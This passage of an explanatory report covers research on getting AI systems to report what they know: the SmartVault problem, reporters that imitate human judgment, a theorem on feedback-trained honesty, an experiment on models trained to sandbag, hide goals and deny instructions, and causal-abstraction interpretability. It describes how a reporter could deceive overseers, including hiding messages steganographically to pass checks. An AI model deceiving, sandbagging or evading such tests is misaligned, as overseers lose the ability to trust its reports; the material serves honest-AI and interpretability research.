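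The picture's explanation can no longer leave out the process that produces the picture. If it drew the picture uniformly, it would change how often the cat is lying down among ill cats and among healthy ones (unless the picture shows the cat lying down exactly half the time). All three explanations in the indirect correspondence therefore cost K + 1 + r, and the totals are:

intended = K + 1 + (K + 1 + r) + q = 2K + 2 + r + q

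indirect = 3(K + 1 + r) + g = 3K + 3 + 3r + g

The indirect correspondence costs less once

q > K + 1 + 2r + g

With 100 cells, a picture that takes 300 gates and an inference that takes 20 operations, the threshold is 721 gates. If illness takes 1,000 gates to compute, the intended total is 1,502 and the indirect total is 1,223. The algorithm would then select the indirect computation, which guesses from the picture whether the cat is ill, even though the cells determine the answer.

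Inference can therefore take less compute than translation, at least under this way of counting, which answers Christiano's open question. This is less likely when the picture takes more compute, because the indirect correspondence includes the picture's computation three times and the intended one includes it only once. It is more likely when the concept is more complicated. The compute needed for inference, g, depends only on the human model, so it does not rise when developers train a larger network.

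The AI model arguably does not know whether the cat is ill, because it never computes the 1,000-gate function and the picture depends only loosely on the illness. In a later discussion, Christiano proposed to count something as known only if the model behaves differently because of it and predicts better as a result. He had some hope, but no proof, that translating such knowledge takes no more compute than the prediction itself plus an amount h that depends only on the human model. If he is right, q is at most r + h, and the indirect correspondence could take less compute only if h were larger than K + 1 + r + g, which it would not be for a large enough AI model. Christiano regarded the definition of knowledge as the main part of the problem that was still not well defined.

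### The defects Christiano listed

#### Exact matching

Christiano called this requirement totally unrealistic, since even a full simulation of the AI model would not reproduce people's inaccurate beliefs. He wanted a way to balance compute against how well the probabilities fit.

Suppose people in the two-cell example think there is a cat in the room 30% of the time, when the true figure is 36%. The intended correspondence gives 36%, so it fails the exact test. The indirect one uses the mistaken figure in its inference and gives 34.4%, which is closer to people's 30%, but it also raises the probability of tampering from 10% to 11.5%. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* compares models by their Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. By this measure, the intended correspondence is off by 0.012 bits in total and the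 indirect one by 0.008.

If we simply added compute and misfit together, the intended correspondence would still have the lowest total unless each bit of misfit counted as more than about 2,000 operations. It is unclear where to set that rate, because a high rate favours whichever correspondence reproduces people's mistakes and a low rate allows correspondences that barely fit.

Wentworth and Lorell need less agreement, since their two agents only have to agree on the observables that the theorem uses. For those observables, though, the basic theorem also assumes identical predictions.

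#### Uniform inputs

Christiano thought that the uniform draws in step 1 of the algorithm were unlikely to work in general.

A uniform draw can make a false probability look correct. Let T be 1 in a random fifth of the cat pictures. If T's explanation contains only the picture, half the pictures show a cat, so T is 1 with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, exactly as in the human model. But the true frequency of cat pictures is 0.424, so the true frequency of T is 0.424 × 0.2, or about 0.085. Let C be 1 in all the other cat pictures and in about a quarter of those where T is 1. C then has the right probability of 0.36, and the picture still shows a cat exactly when C or T is 1. This correspondence passes every test although it depends only on the picture. Only the explanation for C has to include the process that produced the picture.

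With two cells, this takes 13 units of compute, more than the 9 for the intended correspondence. With five cells, and a lower probability for each so that there is still a cat 36% of the time, it takes 19, less than the 21 for the intended correspondence. So if we allow randomised functions, the algorithm can choose a wrong correspondence even for a simple concept like the cat.

The obvious repair, drawing each variable with its true overall frequency, makes things worse in the example. Christiano noted that this repair would be easy, but that most of what matters is in the correlations between variables. The note M now comes out at 0.36 without the cells, so the explanation for C takes 1 unit of compute instead of 3. Reading the note then takes 8 units in total, while the intended correspondence still takes 9.

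The small change to the sampling helps the indirect correspondence even more. Each of its explanations needs only the picture, sampled with the right frequency, so the total is 3 + g. That is 9 in the two-cell example, the same as for the intended correspondence, and 23 against 1,502 in the example with the ill cat. Christiano had not wanted to rely on the compute needed to repeat the process behind the observations. The change removes that compute and leaves only what inference needs.

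One could also let an explanation specify correlations. Christiano objected that an explanation could then specify that the person inside the network is accurate, and the correspondence could copy that person's answers. In the two-cell example, the explanation for the picture could draw M, H and the picture together from a table in which the picture shows a cat whenever M or H is 1. The compute required would be 5 for reading the note and 8 for the intended correspondence. He thought a more flexible system was probably necessary and that there were many options, but he did not have one that worked.

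#### Overlapping explanations

The two cells and H each appear in two of the intended explanations, and the algorithm counts them both times. Christiano expected a lot of such overlap in realistic cases. He feared that it would favor some other correspondence that avoids the overlap, as the one with the random fifth does by simulating the picture only once.

But counting the simulation only once brings back the problem of copied answers. If one simulation served all three explanations, the intended correspondence would take 6 units of compute, 5 for the simulation and 1 for its gate. Reading the note would also take 6, all for the simulation and none for the function.

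A single shared simulation would also change the comparison with inference. For K cells, the intended total would be K + 1 + r + q and the indirect total K + 1 + r + g. The intended correspondence would then take less compute only if translating a human concept (q) took less than inferring it (g).

#### Structural assumptions

The algorithm assumes that both models are Bayes nets and that one can translate the human variables one at a time. Christiano accepted that some structure is legitimate, because people's beliefs have more structure than a bare probability distribution and a network's architecture constrains its computation. But he thought the algorithm assumes much more than this. He also noted, without elaborating, that there was something tricky about uniformity in the model and in the functions.

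Even with these assumptions, the algorithm does not test whether C and T are independent, as they are in the human model. It checks only the probability of each variable given its parents, and C and T have none. Suppose hackers strike only when the room is empty, and the overall frequency of hacking is still 10%. All three explanations still give the right probabilities, so the correspondence passes, even though the camera now shows a cat in 46% of pictures and the human model predicts 42.4%.

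An additional test for independence would catch this. In a comment on *Answering questions honestly given world-model mismatches*, Christiano suggested that requiring a system's beliefs to satisfy conditional independences might also rule out HumanAnswer. The test would not rule out the randomised indirect correspondence in the original two-cell example. Over all pictures, that correspondence sets both C and T to 1 with probability 0.424 × 0.085, or 0.036, which is exactly the 0.36 × 0.1 that independence requires.

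## The SmartVault: training a system to report what it knows

The algorithm that takes compute into account searches over correspondences between two Bayes nets that are already written down. Developers with a trained network have no such net, and would also have to get the correspondence by training. In December 2021, Christiano and colleagues described this version of the problem using a story about a vault.

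### The predictor and the reporter

The SmartVault is a building that protects a diamond with many sensors and actuators. The right combination of actuators can stop even very sophisticated robbers, but people cannot work out these combinations, so an AI system operates the actuators. Its core is the predictor, a network that takes the video so far and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will record next. People rate predicted videos, another model learns to predict their ratings, and the system searches for actions that lead to a highly rated video. The search may find actions that swap the diamond for a fake or make the camera show an old picture.

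The developers want to ask whether the diamond is still there, so they attach a reporter to the predictor. The reporter reads the predictor's internal variables and answers questions. The developers train it on cases that people can judge with confidence, such as those where a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering is obvious. They need its answers to stay correct when a much stronger AI chooses the actions.

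Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the people who label the training data both reason with Bayes nets, to see which reporters this training could produce. The predictor fixes the nodes for the actions and the first part of the video, computes the joint distribution of the other nodes given these values, and reads off the second part of the video. Its nodes could represent anything from the voltage on a wire to the contents of each point (x, y, z) in space. The people see the actions and both parts of the video, infer the values of the nodes in their own net, and use those values to answer questions.

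The direct translator computes each human node from the predictor's nodes, using the intended correspondence c. Suppose people have one node for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" and "out of the country". The translator checks the points (x, y, z) until it finds the diamond, then looks up which value covers that point. The human simulator uses the indirect correspondence c*. It takes only the actions and the video from the predictor and infers the human nodes from them as a person would. After an undetectable theft, the translator's answer is that the diamond is gone, and the simulator's is that it is safe.

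The two reporters give the same answers on the training cases. If the labels contain systematic mistakes, the simulator has the lower training error because it reproduces those mistakes.

### The builder and the breaker

Christiano and colleagues do their research as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy, and the breaker describes a predictor for which it might fail. The builder then says which reporter training should produce in that case, and the breaker names a bad reporter that it could produce instead. The builder can respond that the case makes no sense or that training would produce the good reporter. If that argument succeeds, the breaker needs a new case, and otherwise the builder needs a new strategy.

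The breaker's case can be unlikely, because Christiano and colleagues want strategies that work for any predictor. They fear that a method that works for human-level systems could fail soon afterwards, leaving no time to find another. In the breaker's case, though, the reporter must give a plainly wrong answer about something concrete while the predictor has the relevant information, for example when the predictor predicts a picture of a diamond because a fake will replace the real one.

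The first few rounds are about training data. The builder suggests that a person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and label the results. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of weaknesses 7, 9 and 42 and exploits 9, while an observer checks 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer gets this case wrong in training. The breaker replies with a simulator that does better inference in the same human model and checks all 100. This simulator also fits the new data, but it misses an attack based on a fact about transistors that nobody knows.

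The builder could have AI assistants teach people such facts. However, gradient descent may discover them with far less compute than it takes to turn them into science that people can follow. People could also adopt whichever Bayes net predicts the videos best, but that net may have no node for a diamond at all. Christiano and colleagues conclude that better data is not enough, and that training must also penalise something about how the reporter works:

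loss = error on the questions + λ · penalty

The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. Both reporters answer every training question correctly, so the penalty alone decides between them.

### Penalising complexity

The case for penalising complexity is that the simulator has to contain the entire human model, including how the concepts relate, while the translator only needs a function for each concept. The developers could train a separate reporter for one question, such as where the diamond is. The translator would then need very few functions, but the simulator would still need the whole model.

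The breaker's counterexample, which Christiano had already noted, is that a larger predictor can make the translation longer while the human model stays the same. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with a predictor that models physics at finer and finer levels, from rigid bodies to molecules, atoms and fields. They admit that the example is unrealistic and that the physical world has only finite complexity, but add that existing networks already look complicated enough inside to make the worry plausible.

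### When the human simulator is faster

Penalizing computation time looks more promising. The simulator has to do inference in the whole human net to answer even a simple question, whereas the translator may be able to look up the answer.

Let t be the number of operations that the translator needs after the predictor has finished, and h the number that the simulator needs to answer the training questions correctly. The simulator is faster exactly when h < t, so which one is faster for large networks depends on how t and h change as the predictor grows.

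The translator's time, t, can grow without limit. If the predictor has 10¹³ nodes, answering almost any question may require looking at a great many of them, which takes a long time even if the work at each node is trivial.

If exact inference in the human net is feasible, h is a constant, because it depends only on the human net. The simulator is then faster for every predictor above a certain size.

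Exact inference is not feasible in general, though. For example, someone who sees an encrypted message would have to break the code to infer the text. A simulator therefore has to approximate, and its answers improve with more compute. The translator can instead reuse the inference the predictor has already done in its own net, and the compute this saves may increase with the size of the predictor.

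But the simulator only has to solve the inference problems that affect its error in training. If these are easy, h is bounded again and the simulator is faster for a large enough predictor. Extremely hard questions do not help either if the predictor cannot solve them. For example, neither reporter could read an encrypted message. The translator is faster only if the training set contains questions that take a lot of inference in human terms, the predictor has resolved them, and no shortcut brings the simulator's time below t.

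Whether the translator or the simulator is faster depends heavily on the questions. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the translator has to read one in a million of the 10¹³ nodes, so t is 10 million, and the simulator needs 1,000 operations to check one possible attack. If every attack in training exploits one of the 100 weaknesses, the simulator finishes after 100,000 operations and is 100 times faster than the translator. If every attack combines six of them, there are about 1.2 billion combinations, and checking them all takes the simulator more than 100,000 times as long as the translator. But even then, if each weakness leaves its own trace in the video, the simulator can check the weaknesses one at a time and again needs only 100,000 operations.

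Christiano and colleagues compare the two reporters more concretely in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by fixed rules. The predictor tracks every cell. People see only the number of live cells in each 1,000 by 1,000 block, and think in terms of objects with typical sizes and movements. To find an object, the translator must check every cell of the corresponding pattern, so its running time is proportional to the pattern's size. The simulator checks every history of objects that a person could imagine against the counts, which would be extremely slow for small patterns. But Christiano and colleagues assume that people's observations become coarser as the patterns get larger. The simulator's running time then grows more slowly than the number of cells, so it is faster than the translator once the patterns are large enough.

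A time penalty can fail for a tiny predictor too. Take the room from the previous section, with two cells and a camera, and suppose nobody hacks the camera in the training cases, so the picture is always right. The simulator copies the picture and needs no gates, while the translator needs one gate to combine the two cells, so the penalty favors the simulator. The algorithm that counts compute rejected the copied picture because the cat's overall probability came out wrong, and it also included the compute used to produce the picture. A penalty on the reporter's running time doesn't check that probability or include that compute.

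Christiano and colleagues found this counterexample much less discouraging than the one for complexity. They could not rule out that a clever choice of training questions would make the translator reliably faster, and left the question open.

### Penalising late variables

We can also count the compute upstream of the variables the reporter reads toward its total, as in Christiano's earlier notes. This reverses the result in the two-cell room, where the translator's answer takes two random draws and one gate (3 units) and the picture takes three draws and two gates (5 units).

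The same should hold in the vault. Suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and the screen rips much later. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed the theft, but the simulator can't answer until the end of the video, because its answer depends on whether people would notice.

The breaker's counterexample uses a more careful robber, who first tampers with the camera so that it always shows the diamond, and steals only if nobody can find out. At the moment of tampering, the predictor has not yet computed whether a theft will happen, but the tampering already ensures that people will see nothing wrong. A reporter can save time if it stops as soon as it finds that either the diamond is safe or people will believe it is. Here it would stop at the tampering and report that the diamond is safe. If this shortcut saves any time in training,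 training may select it.

Christiano and colleagues considered a related penalty that grows with the logarithm of the number of predictors a reporter works with. A translator fits only one predictor, but the simulator reads only actions and videos, so it works with any predictor that represents those in the same way. The simulator can avoid the penalty by first checking whether the predictor is the expected one and giving nonsense answers if it is not. This check adds little to the simulator's description if the predictor is easy to describe, for instance because it applies the same few physical laws to a huge number of atoms.

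### Requiring consistency

Developers can also compare a reporter's answers across many cases. Suppose a robber will steal the diamond unless the vault stops them. The vault succeeds in 1% of cases and tampers with the camera in another 1%, so the diamond looks safe about 2% of the time. Some action sequences have an innocent-looking feature X, such as reading the same memory location repeatedly. In the predictor's net, X corrupts nearby memory and raises the probability of tampering to 49%. People notice X but think it makes no difference.

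The diamond looks safe in about half of the cases with X. For each of these videos, the simulator assigns equal probability to tampering and a successful defence, and very little to both together, since either is enough to explain the video. Over all cases with X, it reports tampering about 25% of the time, a safe diamond about 25% of the time, and both less than 1% of the time, compared with about 6% if the two were independent. The translator reports tampering in 49% of cases, a safe diamond in 1%, and both in about 0.5%, which is the rate expected under independence. A penalty on unexplained correlations would therefore favour the translator.

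In the two-cell room, a test for independence could not detect the randomised indirect correspondence, because both models assigned the picture the same probability. Here the models differ in how often the diamond looks safe, which produces the suspicious correlation.

A more elaborate simulator can correct for this. It looks for features like X where its answers will be correlated, and shifts those answers in the opposite direction. To choose the direction, it must learn whether people overestimate or underestimate how often the diamond looks safe. Running the predictor many times would take too much compute, but a smaller model may be enough. If the human net has N nodes, the smaller model 2N and the predictor 10¹² · N, the simulator can run the smaller model many times and still be faster than the translator. Christiano and colleagues consider this counterexample far from conclusive, and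 think another consistency check might give the translator a large advantage in compute.

Christiano and colleagues were probably most excited about a variant that looks at why a reporter is consistent. People expect a diamond that is in the room after 10 minutes to be there after 11. If the predictor has one neuron for each of these two facts and a large weight between them, the weight very quickly explains why the translator's answers fit this expectation. For the simulator, the explanation must account for correlations in the video and then for the inference that people draw from them. Preferring reporters with simple reasons is close to what the compute-priced algorithm does, although Christiano and colleagues did not have a definition of a reason. Their views on the whole problem differed, and Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that it has a solution that works in the worst case.

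### The prize contest

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new proposals. It received 197 and paid $274,000, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. To win a prize, a proposal had to overcome every counterexample the organisers had listed so far. They then described a further counterexample for each family of winning proposals.

About half of the prizes went to proposals that train the reporter to be useful for another task. A second AI uses the reporter's answers to do that task, such as guessing the predictor's activations, and training rewards the reporter when the second AI succeeds. The translator's answers contain information about the predictor's state in a simple form. The simulator could again use the predictor's state as a random seed, but a second AI with limited compute would struggle to recover that state from the resulting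 answers.

The breaker responds with steganography, hiding a message inside an innocent-looking text. A reporter can encode a lot of information in its choice of words, or in arbitrary answers to questions that people are unsure about. Contestants responded by allowing only a few possible answers and requiring them to be consistent. The reporter can still choose which possible world to describe, and could encode its message in events on the dark side of the moon, which no other answer depends on. Developers can leave out such remote questions, but when tampering is possible, the video doesn't settle what is happening in the vault either. The Alignment Research Center considered it a substantial extra assumption that a reporter could encode messages this way with little compute.

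Another winning proposal requires answers to change continuously. Suppose a robber puts up a screen in one second, then in half a second, then in a quarter, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames of the video. The simulator's answer changes abruptly at the tenth attempt, while the translator's hardly changes. The proposal resembles Christiano's earlier idea that a good correspondence should map similar states to similar states. The counterexample is a predictor that describes the world in sentences, because inserting "not" barely changes its activations but greatly changes the world it describes.

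Several contestants proposed limiting how many activations the reporter may read. If the reporter can choose which ones to read in each case, it can sometimes work out what people will believe from fewer activations than it needs to work out the truth. If the developers choose the activations in advance, the translator may miss the ones it needs, because a predictor that keeps a list of statements could store the same fact in a different place each time.

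Abram Demski proposed testing the reporter by changing the predictor's state. The developers pick a question and an answer different from the one the reporter gave, make the smallest change to the state that leads the reporter to give the new answer, and recompute everything that depends on the changed variables. People then judge whether the reporter's other answers are plausible. A bad reporter can pass this test by checking one fixed part of the state. If that part looks normal, the reporter simulates a person who sees the video. If it has changed, the reporter treats the change as a coded instruction and simulates a person who assumes the new answer is true. A very small change is enough to encode this instruction, so the search for the smallest change would find it first.

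The last idea was to train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors and keep the differences between successive reporters simple. This could fail if a predictor starts using an entirely new way of predicting. Even if the new method has little weight at first, the translator needs a complete second translation for it, which may be more complex than adding a human simulator for this part.

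### The 2026 impossibility theorem

The penalties in the 2021 report depend on how the reporter works or on how its answers relate across cases. Friedl and colleagues prove that feedback on individual answers cannot guarantee honesty on its own. They use causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with two extra kinds of node. A decision node represents an agent's choice, and its parents are what the agent observes when choosing. A utility node gives the agent's score in training.

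In their main example, an AI system answers questions about the weather. It receives a question Q and a report with measurements of temperature (M₁), rainfall (M₂) and wind speed (M₃), then chooses an answer D. Sunshine, Y, affects the measurements, but neither the system nor its developers observe it. The developers can check an answer about temperature against the report, but they cannot check an answer about sunshine against Y, so the diagram has no arrow from Y to the utility node U.

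The environment may change after training. Reports from a hotter country, for example, may have a mean temperature of 20°C instead of 10°C. Friedl and colleagues define an agent as a function that returns a policy (a rule for choosing answers) for each such change. A robustly capable agent returns an optimal policy for every change. Suppose the wind gauge jams at zero and the developers score the answers against another station. A robustly capable agent then estimates the wind from the other measurements instead of answering "no wind".

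With A for the agent's own model of the world, an honest answer y to a question about Y satisfies, for every other possible value ŷ,

P_A(Y = y | observations) ≥ P_A(Y = ŷ | observations)

If the agent's model gives sunshine a probability of 60%, and rain and fog 20% each, "sunshine" is the honest answer even on a day that turns out foggy. It isn't truthful on that day, because a truthful answer matches the actual weather. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the environment, honest and truthful policies are the same if the agent is capable enough and its observations determine the answer. One might therefore hope to make such an agent honest by rewarding true answers.

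The proof that this is not guaranteed compares two ways of scoring the answers. Let E be the evaluator's best guess about Y.

- U gives one point if the answer is the most probable value of Y, given what the agent observes.
- Ũ gives one point if the answer equals E.

If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, the same policies are optimal under U and Ũ in every training situation. An agent that maximises Ũ in all situations is therefore optimal under U throughout training, and a training procedure that could produce any optimal agent may produce this one. By assumption, the evaluator's best guess is wrong in at least one situation outside training. The agent gives that guess as its answer, which scores one point under Ũ and none under U.

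Adding more correct labels does not change this as long as one such situation remains. The theorem therefore implies that no strategy relying only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest agent. It does not establish how often such a strategy would fail, so an indifferent procedure might still produce honest agents most of the time.

It also does not rule out any criterion that inspects the computation, such as a penalty on running time or on the compute used to produce an answer. Nobody has proved that all such penalties fail. The objections to them are the breaker's counterexamples, each of which works only for a predictor with particular properties.

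### An experiment with models that lie

In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) studied how far honesty extends in Claude models from the AI company Anthropic. They call a statement a lie if the model that generates it believes it is false. They did not let any technique use labels or examples from the test settings, because developers would have none for questions they cannot check. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only for scoring.

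There were five settings in which models often lie:

- A prompt gives the model a role that encourages lying.
- A user says that they want to misuse the answer to a multiple-choice question. The researchers kept only questions that Claude Sonnet 3.7 answered correctly without this remark and incorrectly with it.
- A model has learned to solve mathematics problems as well as a stronger model if the prompt contains a password, and only as well as a weaker one otherwise.
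- A model has learned to follow instructions in a cipher that shifts each letter by 19 places, and to deny knowing about them.
- A model has learned to pursue a hidden goal and to conceal it when asked.

The models were honest in 27% of cases on average. Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned them on unrelated examples of a model answering honestly even though the user's prompt encourages deception. This raised the average to 52%, and also prompting the models to be honest raised it to 65%. So honesty extended to settings without labels, but even then about a third of the answers were dishonest.

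Wang and colleagues also tried to detect the lies. Asking a model whether its own earlier statement was true gave an average score of 0.82, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Asking the fine-tuned model instead gave 0.88. Methods that use the activations, such as training a probe to detect whether a statement is true, did worse than either form of asking.

The false answers are not always clearly lies. In the password setting, the researchers had the model write the user's next message without the password. It called 77% of the wrong solutions wrong, but also 40% of the right ones.

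The cipher setting is the closest to the SmartVault. A person who cannot read the cipher cannot tell whether the model's denial is honest, but the model must have decoded the instruction because it follows it. However, the model denies it because the researchers trained it to, whereas a human simulator gives a false answer because people would believe it. The fine-tuning data is also still ambiguous wherever people can judge its answers correctly, since a model could produce those answers either by reporting what it believes or by predicting what people would accept as honest.

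## Matching a causal model to a language model by intervening on it

The reporters in the previous section only read the predictor's variables, but researchers can also overwrite a variable in the middle of a computation and see how the output changes. Suppose a network predicts both a picture and a sound, and in the human model a dog barks whenever there is a cat in the room. Overwriting activations that stand for the cat should change both the picture and the sound, while overwriting activations that stand only for the part of the picture that shows a cat will change just the picture. This test can distinguish the intended correspondence from the indirect one even on data where the camera is always right.

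Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed this idea into a method called causal abstraction. It starts from a small causal model that a person can read. Like a Bayes net, the model is a graph of variables, but a fixed rule, instead of a probability table, determines each variable from its parents. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which sets out the general theory, leaves probability out because it deals with deterministic networks. Researchers then look for an alignment, which pairs each variable of the causal model with a part of the network, and test it by intervening on both. In this report's terms, the causal model is the human model and the alignment is the correspondence. In the published version of the theory, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) present causal abstraction as a theoretical foundation for interpretability research.

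### Adding three numbers

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with a network that adds three digits x, y and z. A person might add the first two digits and then add the third. The causal model therefore has the variables S₁ = x + y and w = z, and its output is S₁ + w. The alignment pairs S₁ with a group of activations L₁, and w with another group L₂. Researchers don't know in advance where these groups are, so they try many candidates.

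They test each candidate with interchange interventions:

1. Run the network on a source input, such as (4, 5, 6), and record the activations at L₁.
2. Run it on a base input, such as (1, 2, 3), but overwrite L₁ with the recorded activations.
3. Do the same in the causal model. S₁ becomes 4 + 5 = 9, so the output is 9 + 3 = 12.
4. Compare the two outputs.

If L₁ contained only x, the network would output 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. If nothing later in the network used L₁, the output would still be 6. Three digits give 1,000 inputs and a million pairs of base and source. If the network's output matches the causal model's for every pair, and also for the interventions on L₂, the causal model is an abstraction of the network. Networks rarely pass such a strict test, so researchers usually report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of interventions where the outputs match.

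Probing, an older technique, establishes less than intervention does. A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a variable, such as x + y, from the network's activations. It can succeed even if the rest of the network ignores those activations.

The main experiment in Geiger and colleagues' 2021 paper used pairs of sentences with several quantifiers, such as "every silly professor sells not every book". The task was to decide whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it, or neither. BERT, an early language model, was right on 88% of the test pairs, and a simpler network on 46%. Interchange interventions showed that BERT partly followed the tree of logical steps the researchers had used to label the data, while the simpler network did not follow it at all.

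### Learning a rotation of the activations

The 2021 method pairs each variable with whole units of the network, which can miss a match. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give the example of a tiny network that outputs "true" exactly when both of its inputs are 1. It has two hidden units:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

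h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The output is "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. The causal model stores x₁ and x₂ separately and then checks whether both are 1.

With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, copying the variable for x₁ from the source into the base makes the causal model output "true". But copying h₁ in the network changes it to 0.60 and leaves h₂ at 0.94, so the sum is 1.54 and the network outputs "false". The match fails because the weights rotate the two inputs by 20 degrees, so each hidden unit mixes both. Rotating the activations back by 20 degrees recovers x₁ and x₂ as separate coordinates. If we copy the first coordinate from the source and then rotate forward again, we get h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 1.28. These add up to 1.88, and the network outputs "true", as the causal model predicts.

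Distributed alignment search finds such a rotation by gradient descent. It keeps the network and the causal model fixed and adjusts only the rotation, so that as many interventions as possible turn out as the causal model predicts. Each variable then corresponds to a few of the rotated coordinates. Researchers have to choose how many, and trying different numbers takes longer when there are more activations. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) avoids this search by learning the number along with the rotation.

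Geiger and colleagues tested the method in 2023 on a small network that receives four objects. The network outputs "true" if the first two are equal and so are the last two, or if neither pair is equal. The causal model computes the two equalities and then compares them. In the first layer of 16 units, the best rotation reached 100% accuracy on the interventions used to find it. A search through groups of whole units reached 60%, and the whole-unit alignment closest to the rotation reached 73%. In the third layer, the rotation reached only 50%, the same as guessing. The two equalities therefore seemed to be available in the first layer but no longer in the third.

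Even perfect accuracy can be misleading about what the network has computed. In a second experiment, Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to judge sentence pairs that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". They found coordinates that matched the variable "the first word entails the second" with 100% accuracy. But a further rotation split these coordinates into two parts that held the two words themselves, with up to 98% accuracy. At this point BERT had stored both words, which is enough to determine whether the first entails the second, but had apparently not yet compared them.

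### Causal scrubbing

An interchange intervention changes a variable and tests whether the output changes as predicted. *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 method from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, instead replaces activations in every way that should leave the output unchanged. A hypothesis in this method consists of a diagram of the network's computation, a simpler diagram that a person can understand, and a correspondence between their nodes. Anything in the network that corresponds to nothing in the simpler diagram counts as irrelevant.

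We can again hypothesise that, in the adding network, L₁ contains x + y and L₂ contains z. To scrub the run on (1, 2, 3), we draw a random input with the same x + y for L₁, such as (3, 0, 8), and another with the same z for L₂, such as (7, 7, 3). The procedure then works backwards towards the input. Since only x and y should matter for L₁, we compute L₁ from a 3, a 0 and a random third digit. If the hypothesis is right, the output is still 6.

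Redwood Research measures how much of the network's performance survives. Loss is the error measure that training minimises, and the score is

loss recovered = (loss with shuffled labels − loss after scrubbing) / (loss with shuffled labels − normal loss)

The researchers used causal scrubbing to test hypotheses about a small transformer that decides whether a sequence of brackets is balanced. A transformer is the kind of network behind current language models, and its attention heads move information between positions in the text. In the basic hypothesis, two heads check that there are as many opening as closing brackets and that the sequence starts with an opening one, while a third head checks that no bracket closes before it opens. Adding details about where the first two heads get their information gave a score of 88%. Adding details about the third head instead gave 84%, and adding both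 gave 72%. More detailed hypotheses allow more replacements, so each inaccuracy has more chances to lower the score.

A second test used a two-layer language model that continues repeated sequences. If B followed A earlier in the text, the model tends to predict B after the next A. The standard account of how its attention heads do this recovered only 35% of the loss. The researchers then revised the account so that the heads compare three consecutive words or word fragments instead of one, and added other routes for the information. The revised account recovered 86%.

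One of the researchers wrote a few months later that he was "pretty confused" about what such percentages mean. It was unclear whether a score of 50% meant that an explanation was mostly right but missing some details, or basically wrong. The low scores contributed to the team's decision to stop researching interpretability.

A high score doesn't guarantee that a hypothesis is true either. If one part of a network applies a rule of thumb and another suppresses it where it doesn't apply, a hypothesis that omits the second part can make the first look more useful than it is. Redwood Research therefore regards these explanations as heuristics that a more specific hypothesis can overturn. Causal scrubbing also can't distinguish two features that always coincide in the data. If the camera is never hacked in the data, "a cat is in the room" and "the picture shows a cat" allow the same replacements.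 In this respect, causal scrubbing is weaker than the test with the barking dog. It can also take a lot of compute, because it follows every path from the output back to the input separately, and the number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis.

### If the correspondence may be any function

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the alignment to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, ask what happens if researchers allow any invertible function of a layer's activations. They prove that such functions match a network perfectly to any algorithm for its task, under five assumptions:

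- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs always lead to different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to assign each step of the algorithm its own unit, in the right order, with at least one unit left over in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

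Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable. For transformers with random real-valued weights, they prove that different inputs almost surely produce different activations. In a small trained network, they compared the activations for 1,280,000 inputs and found no two alike. The assumption about outputs can fail for language models with large vocabularies, but this seems rare in practice.

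The adding network shows how the proof works. Let L₁ be x + y + 0.001y and L₂ be z, and let the network round its output to a whole number. A rival algorithm first adds y and z, then adds x. With (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 9) as the source, replacing the base's y + z with the source's should give 1 + 14 = 15.

The base input (1, 2, 3) produces the activations 3.002 and 3, from which a suitable map can recover all three digits. The map produces two new coordinates that each encode the entire input, and the first is treated as the variable y + z. After the exchange, the first coordinate encodes (4, 5, 9) and the second still encodes (1, 2, 3). The inverse map decodes both, adds 1, 5 and 9, and returns activations that sum to 15, such as 6.4 and 8.6. The match is perfect even though the network never adds y and z, because the map does the addition. Without the trace, (1, 2, 3) and (2,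 1, 3) would produce identical activations, and no map could recover y + z from them.

The general proof uses the same construction. Exchanges can produce only countably many mixtures of codes, but uncountably many activation settings lead to any given output. The inverse map can therefore send each mixture to its own unused setting that leads to the output the algorithm predicts.

This theorem assumes only that the network has learned to solve the task. With an unrestricted map, then, we learn no more about the network's algorithm by looking inside it than we do from its answers. Similar ambiguity occurs in less extreme cases. As Sutter and colleagues note, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) had already found that several algorithms can match the same network, and that one algorithm can match several parts of it.

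### Language models with random weights

The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone can find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps of increasing flexibility. They used reversible networks, whose input can always be recovered from their output. When they repeated the experiment with the four objects, accuracy again fell in the third layer with rotations, but was nearly perfect in all three layers with the flexible maps. The earlier conclusion about where the network stores the two equalities therefore depended on the restriction to rotations. The most flexible map still reached more than 80% accuracy on a network with random weights, which had not learned anything.

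They then used Pythia, a family of language models, in four sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is Juana. The causal model has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. Only the two largest models learn this task. But at all four sizes, a flexible map matched the language model to the causal model perfectly before training, when the language model's weights were still random.

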